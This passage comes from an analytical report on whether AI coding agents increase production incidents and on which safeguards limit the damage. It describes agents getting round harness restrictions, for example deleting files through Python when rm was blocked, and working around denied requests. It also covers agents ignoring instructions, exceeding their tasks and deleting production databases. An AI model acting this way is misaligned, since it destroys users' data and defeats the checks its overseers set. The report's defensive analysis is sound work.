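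DORA's report of May 2026 is about the return on investment in AI. A host of the DevOps Paradox podcast, in the episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), summarises it as a warning that AI without good engineering "just scales your problems". The blogger 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, reports that the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. The model is financial, so this figure may be an assumption rather than a measurement. If the figure is right, failures would rise from 5 in 100 changes before adoption to 12 or 13 in 209 changes after it. About five of the extra failures would come from the higher volume and only about two from the higher rate.

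7ynk3r also credits DORA with a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. That number almost certainly comes from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 242.7% rise, based on data from 22,000 developers, and takes this to mean that the probability of an incident per change more than tripled. Faros's full report, *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, compares low with high AI adoption and explains that the figure is a ratio, not a probability, because several incidents can be linked to one pull request.

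This is the strongest published sign that changes have become riskier, but it is hard to reconcile with other figures. 7ynk3r's post also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both numbers described the same teams, those teams would have merged less than half as many pull requests as before (1.6 / 3.43 ≈ 0.47), whereas Faros AI reports that output rose. The two numbers probably come from different samples or different kinds of average. The tripling of incidents per pull request is a reason to investigate, but it can't be treated as an established rate until someone publishes the underlying counts.

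### Pull requests written by agents

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often AI agents and people introduced bugs in 489 popular open-source Python projects. They examined 2,275 merged pull requests from each group. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

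The comparison favours the agents because developers mostly gave them repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to get right, and because maintainers had already rejected many of the agents' weaker proposals. Maintainers merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The data ends in November 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents of 2026, which may be better but also take on harder work. Also, a bug in an open-source project may never cause an outage.

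### What the vendor surveys measured

Several companies that sell tools for building, checking or monitoring software have published alarming figures. The best known are in New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) and Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026). Similar claims appear in Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* and a survey by Harness (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Main finding | What is missing |
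|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | 200 US managers and executives who help to choose software | 78% saw production incidents rise over 12 months | The size of the rise and the number of changes |
| Lightrun | 200 leaders in reliability engineering and software operations | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production | The figure for human code |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% of organisations have had an AI-related production incident | The number of changes |
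| Harness | 700 engineers and technical managers in five countries | 69% of the heaviest AI users often have deployment problems with AI-generated code | The number of deployments |

New Relic's respondents reported whether incidents had increased, not how many there were. A manager whose company doubled its changes would have reported an increase even if the failure rate stayed the same. Every company in the sample used AI, so the survey also can't show how many would have seen a rise without it. New Relic's claim that AI-generated code produces "measurably worse outcomes" in production is based on managers' impressions, and 94% of those managers rated AI-generated code above human code when reviewing it.

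Lightrun's 43% refers to debugging in production, which doesn't always involve an incident. An engineer may debug a slow page, for example, without any customer losing service. The figure also covers only one point in time, so it can't show that incidents have increased. IT Brief UK's *AI code needs production debugging, Lightrun report finds* (2026) describes the respondents as leaders at large companies in the US, UK and EU, so the figure is weak evidence about small firms like PocketOS.

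The Qodo figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a company that makes many changes is likely to have at least one incident even if each change is very safe. If every company had released 1,000 AI-assisted changes, each with a 0.22% chance of causing an incident, 89% of companies would have had at least one incident (1 − 0.9978^1000 ≈ 0.89). *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True* reports that one in four organisations in the same survey had suffered a full production outage caused by AI-generated code. This finding is more serious because a full outage is operational damage, but the respondents themselves decided what had caused each one.

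Harness found that 45% of the heaviest AI users deploy code at least daily, compared with 15% of those who use AI weekly. People who deploy more often will run into problems more often. The heaviest users' teams also took longer to resolve an incident, 7.6 hours against 6.3, which more frequent deployment alone explains less easily.

The vendor Opsera (2026) analysed data from more than 250,000 developers and found that AI reduced the number of bugs that escaped testing but increased security vulnerabilities per line of code by 15–18%.

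CircleCI (2026) analyzed 28 million runs from September 2025 on its service, which automatically tests and builds customers' code. Only 70.8% of runs on the main version of that code succeeded, the lowest share in five years, according to Thoughtworks, which sponsored the report. A failed run is not a production incident, and often means that an automatic check caught a fault before release. A low success rate may therefore reflect worse code, stricter tests or both.

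### Does AI raise operational risk?

The best argument that AI increases incidents is that it increases the volume of changes. At a constant failure rate, twice as many changes cause twice as many failures, and AI clearly helped the developers in He and colleagues' study produce more. DORA's correlation and Faros AI's incident data suggest that the failure rate may be rising as well. Reviewers are also paying less attention. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no outside review or comment.

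*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at pull requests from 224 organisations and found that attention, measured by human comments per thousand lines, had fallen for all kinds of changes, not only AI-written ones. AI-written changes got a human review less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it.

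The opposing view is that AI-assisted changes are no more likely to fail than others. The best evidence for it is that the revert rate stayed stable in He and colleagues' study as AI-written changes grew to 90% of the total, and that bug rates were similar in Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' comparison. Both studies used records of actual changes, so they are more reliable than surveys of managers' impressions, but neither measured outages or lost data.

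The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about the number of failures and the other about the failure rate per change. There is fairly good, though mostly indirect, evidence that AI leads to more incidents in total, but the evidence that each change has become more dangerous is weak and contradictory. None of these studies recorded how many organisations a single incident affected, so they can't show whether systemic failures are becoming more common.

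Measuring how often AI-assisted changes cause incidents would require records that link each incident to the change or command that caused it. For every change, a company would record whether an agent wrote it, how large it was, which system it affected and who reviewed it. For every incident, it would record how long customers lost service and whether any data was permanently lost. It would also have to log the commands that agents run directly, or it would miss deletions like the one at PocketOS. Randomly assigning similar tasks to developers with and without agents would prevent the easier tasks from going mostly to agents.

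A single company could run such a study. A standard statistical test needs about 8,200 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%. The company that He and colleagues studied produced nearly 200,000 pull requests in 28 months.

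## Which safeguards limit the damage

A company can limit the damage its coding agents do without knowing how often they fail. Most of the useful safeguards are ordinary engineering practices that predate coding agents. Some act before a risky action, some during it, some while a fault is spreading, and some only afterwards.

### Before the action

Many users rely on written instructions, such as telling the agent never to touch the production database, but these instructions don't block the agent from doing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that unfollowed instructions contributed to 56 of them. In some cases the agent violated an instruction that was still in its context. In others the harness had dropped the instruction when it condensed a long session, so a model that followed instructions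 perfectly would still have missed it.

A token with narrow permissions is a real barrier if the system that holds the data enforces them. A database that refuses all deletions from a given token, for example, refuses them however the agent sends them. Restrictions inside the harness are easier to get around. Filters that search commands for dangerous patterns failed in 52 of the reports. An agent blocked from using rm, the usual command for deleting files, can still use Python's delete function or many other routes. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could get around the restrictions through the command line.

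Narrow permissions take work to set up, and people remove them when they get in the way. Zhong and colleagues count rigid rules as a cause in 130 reports. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

After a user denies a request, an agent may also try another way to complete the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, points out that agents do this by design. The PocketOS agent responded to its login problem in much the same way. Practitioners in the study also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

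Separating staging from production keeps a mistake in one from reaching the other. Replit gave development and production their own databases after the SaaStr deletion, according to SFist. Separation means paying for and maintaining a second set of servers, which is partly why Grigorev decided against it for his second website.

A company can also remove the dangerous command. Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, removed the command for resetting a database in version 8, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. This is the vendor's own account and includes no test of the change's effect. An agent that has the database password could still send a deletion command directly to the database.

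### At the moment of the action

Asking a person to confirm an action has often failed. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt did not include enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

People also read less carefully as prompts accumulate. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing because of time pressure, tiredness and too much information. Code review has the same problem. At the 802-developer company, pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. A developer with 30 minutes a day for 300 prompts has six seconds for each, but would have ten minutes for each if only the three that could destroy production data needed approval.

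One way companies have tried to reduce approval prompts is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but adds that it works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as running tests, and repeated requests to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off.

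Instead of asking the user, an agent can have a second model approve its actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative commercial agents offer. Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, but it can miss overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, on the AmPermBench benchmark, automated systems missed some cases in which agents exceeded their authority after deliberately ambiguous requests.

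AWS took a third approach after the Cost Explorer outage by requiring a colleague to review access to production. Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" but names only this one. A colleague is more likely than the agent's user to question a strange plan, but the review takes a second engineer's time and can become as automatic as clicking on a prompt.

A dry run helps the reviewer by listing what a command would change without changing it. Terraform's list of planned deletions would have shown Grigorev that his production database was about to be deleted. But a dry run protects only against changes that go through it. Railway's dashboard, as Abdelwahab explains, collects changes and shows them for review before they take effect, but the PocketOS agent bypassed that step by calling the API directly. A dry run can also miss some effects, because a script may behave differently when it runs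 for real.

### While a fault spreads

Checks on the size and content of a file, staged rollouts and isolated segments all aim to stop a fault before it reaches everyone. Cloudflare has published the most detailed account of introducing them. After its November 2025 outage, it had a second one on 5 December, when another instant configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2026) reports in *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete* that it has since changed several things:

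- A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and reverses a bad change automatically. Cloudflare already did this for software.
- If a program receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, it lets traffic through without the feature that needed the file.
- Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Changes reach free customers first.

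The second change would probably have made the November outage minor, because the machines would have rejected the oversized file and kept using the one from five minutes earlier. Protection is weaker while machines run with an old file, which misses new kinds of bot, or with no file, which leaves them unable to detect any. A check can also contain the same error as the file it examines, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

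Staged rollouts delay urgent changes, but perhaps by less than engineers fear. Cloudflare, for example, started more than 50 staged releases of its Workers system in one week. Staged rollouts miss faults that cause no visible symptoms in the first stage, as happened when Anthropic's models gave degraded answers. They also use the first group of customers as testers, and Cloudflare chose its non-paying customers for that group.

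An emergency stop halts a release, or a fleet of agents, at once. It can't save a database that is deleted in nine seconds, but it could have limited the eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines. The stop must also work when other systems fail. OpenAI's engineers could not quickly remove faulty telemetry in December 2024 because it had overloaded the controls they needed. Cloudflare had a similar weakness because it protects its internal tools with its own products. It has built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

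Shutting off AI systems can itself cause an outage. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes a warning that taking AI out of payments or fraud checks without a fallback would be an operational incident. The same source recommends slowing a system down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it only as a last resort. Telukunta and colleagues propose a similar rule for fleets of agents, in which the company sets an allowance for bad decisions and agents lose autonomy as they use it up.

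### After the action

Jarmak describes keeping backups separate as putting the recovery path outside the failure domain. Jarmak also warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests and still be destroyed if the credentials it depends on are stolen. Suppose a company has two backups that each fail one time in ten. Both fail one time in a hundred if the failures are independent, but they may fail together far more often if the same token can delete both. Backups also cost money to store, miss any changes made since the last copy, and need regular test restores.

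On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced the 48-hour delay on deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups and will review how customers choose a token's scope.

The delay has drawbacks too. When Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* introduced automatic snapshots before the deletion of some storage volumes, it warned that customers might have to pay for them. Delays can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, on Railway's forum, meirelon reported that deletions had no effect and kept repeating them, because the volumes stayed in the list during the 48-hour delay. An agent could easily make the same mistake and try something more drastic. Another customer tried to recover data by reattaching a deleted volume. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway's support bot explains that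 this doesn't work because the volume is frozen, and that the correct way to restore it is through the emailed link.

A 48-hour recovery window can also run out over a weekend. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the data is already gone.

Rollback works well for code because every version is in the project's history. Databases are harder to roll back because restoring yesterday's copy also removes today's legitimate orders. The Stack reports that in the SaaStr case, Lemkin reversed the damage by hand within a couple of hours.

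### Undoing an agent's work

Ordinary rollback tools don't identify which changes an agent made, so researchers are building tools that do. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, meaning the text it works from, which can always be restored to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which can be reversed only if the particular action allows it. If only the outside changes are reversed, the agent's context may still describe a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both together and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

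Zhong and colleagues built and tested YoloFS, a system that holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state.

One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten of the tasks and asked the user what to do in the other. With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, and only the user could have rejected it. In one of these, a release script deleted the source folder, and the agent considered the deletion part of the release.

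YoloFS did not hinder Claude Code on 112 routine tasks. The agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. But the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a program stood in for the user. Nobody has shown that a tired developer reviewing a list of several hundred changes would catch the three cases the agent missed.

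YoloFS also covers only files on the user's machine, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent's request to Railway. For outside systems, researchers use compensating actions, a technique from databases in which each step has a matching step that cancels it, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps and shows them to the user before the user approves the action. This would be a good test for any approval prompt, because the user should take longer over a command if the tool can't list the steps that would undo it.

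This research is still at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### The safeguards set against the incidents

The table shows the estimated effect each safeguard would have had in seven of the incidents, assuming that it worked as designed and that reviewers read what they approved.

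| Safeguard | PocketOS | SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | Cost Explorer | AWS, October 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Dry run and confirmation | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Check on size or content | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
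| Staged rollout across segments | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Emergency stop and rollback | No effect | Reduced | No effect | Unclear | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Separate backups | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unclear | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Delayed deletion | Reduced | Unclear | Reduced | Unclear | Unclear | No effect | No effect |

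No safeguard that would have stopped the agents' deletions would also have helped with the three systemic outages. If a company responds to the PocketOS incident by restricting what its tokens allow, an agent could still write a faulty update without exceeding its permissions, because writing updates is its job. Only the checks and the staged rollout could then keep the update from reaching every customer.

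### Does only prevention work against irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that neither detection nor reversibility can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. In their example for a single agent, an irreversible event costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of episodes under the worst conditions they consider. The average loss in the worst 1% of episodes is therefore at least about $30,000 (50,000 × 0.0059 / 0.01). In their simulation it is about $148,000, because most such events cost far more than the minimum. The company's limit for this average is $2,500, which monitoring and recovery alone cannot meet.

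The result follows from how Nagaraj and Lee define the irreversible part of the harm, as something that only prevention can reduce, which rules out any benefit from recovery. This is reasonable for an action that is final, but whether deleting a database is final depends on the system's design. The same command to Railway's API destroyed a volume immediately in April 2026 and could be undone for 48 hours in May.

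If delayed deletion and separate backups made most deletions recoverable at negligible cost, recovery would have to work about 98.3% of the time, or fail at most once in 59 deletions, to bring $148,000 down to $2,500. That is demanding but possible for a company that tests its backups. Nagaraj and Lee's cheapest solution is similar, since it makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible. They could fairly reply that delaying every deletion is a form of prevention. The disagreement would then be mostly about words, and both sides would recommend building the delay.

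Many systems have no such arrangement. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, the loss was permanent. These users often lost personal files without a backup or work not yet saved to the project's history. People are more likely to report permanent losses, so the true share is probably lower.

Some actions cannot be undone, however carefully engineers design the system. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't reverse the exposure of customer records that a stranger has already seen. Refunding a payment or apologising for an email compensates for the action without undoing it. Only prevention fully addresses this kind of harm. Recovery also takes time even when it works. The rental firms had already lost a Saturday of normal business by the time Railway restored the data.

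### A second model as a backup supplier

A company can set up its agents to switch to another provider's model when the first one fails. This should help in an outage like OpenAI's in December 2024, when the provider's whole service stopped. The company has to pay for a second contract and test its agents with both models, because a harness tuned for one may work badly with the other. The gateway that switches between models can also fail. If thousands of companies switch at the same moment, they may overload the second provider.

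A backup model is much less useful when the first model keeps answering but answers badly, because no error message triggers the switch. During Anthropic's problems in 2025, using the same model on a different cloud would have avoided most of the bad answers.

A second supplier doesn't give a company a fully independent opinion, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the reserve needed to cover bad outcomes was $153 per agent for 256 independent agents and $782 per agent for 256 agents that shared a model. Real models from different companies fall somewhere between these two cases. Switching to a second model also can't restore a database that the first has already deleted.

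### Has anyone measured the effect?

None of the four companies has published a measurement of whether its changes reduced damage. Railway says this kind of deletion can't happen again, which is believable for volumes but not for commands run inside a database. Amazon gives no results for mandatory peer review, and the reports on Replit's changes describe only what it added. Cloudflare says its work would have avoided both outages and that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Its explanation of the mechanism is convincing, but its claims are still predictions.

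The effect of safeguards is hard to measure because major outages are rare. A company that averages one a year has a 37% chance of a year without any, even if nothing improves. The chance of having none for three years is about 5%.

Smaller events would provide evidence sooner. Cloudflare could publish how many faulty changes its staged rollouts stopped in the first stage, and Railway could count the volumes that customers restored within the 48-hour window. Companies can also cause failures on purpose to test recovery. Jarmak recommends interrupting an agent at chosen points in its work to see whether the system recovers correctly. A company could test its backups in a similar way by deleting a copy of its production database and timing how long its engineers take to restore the data.
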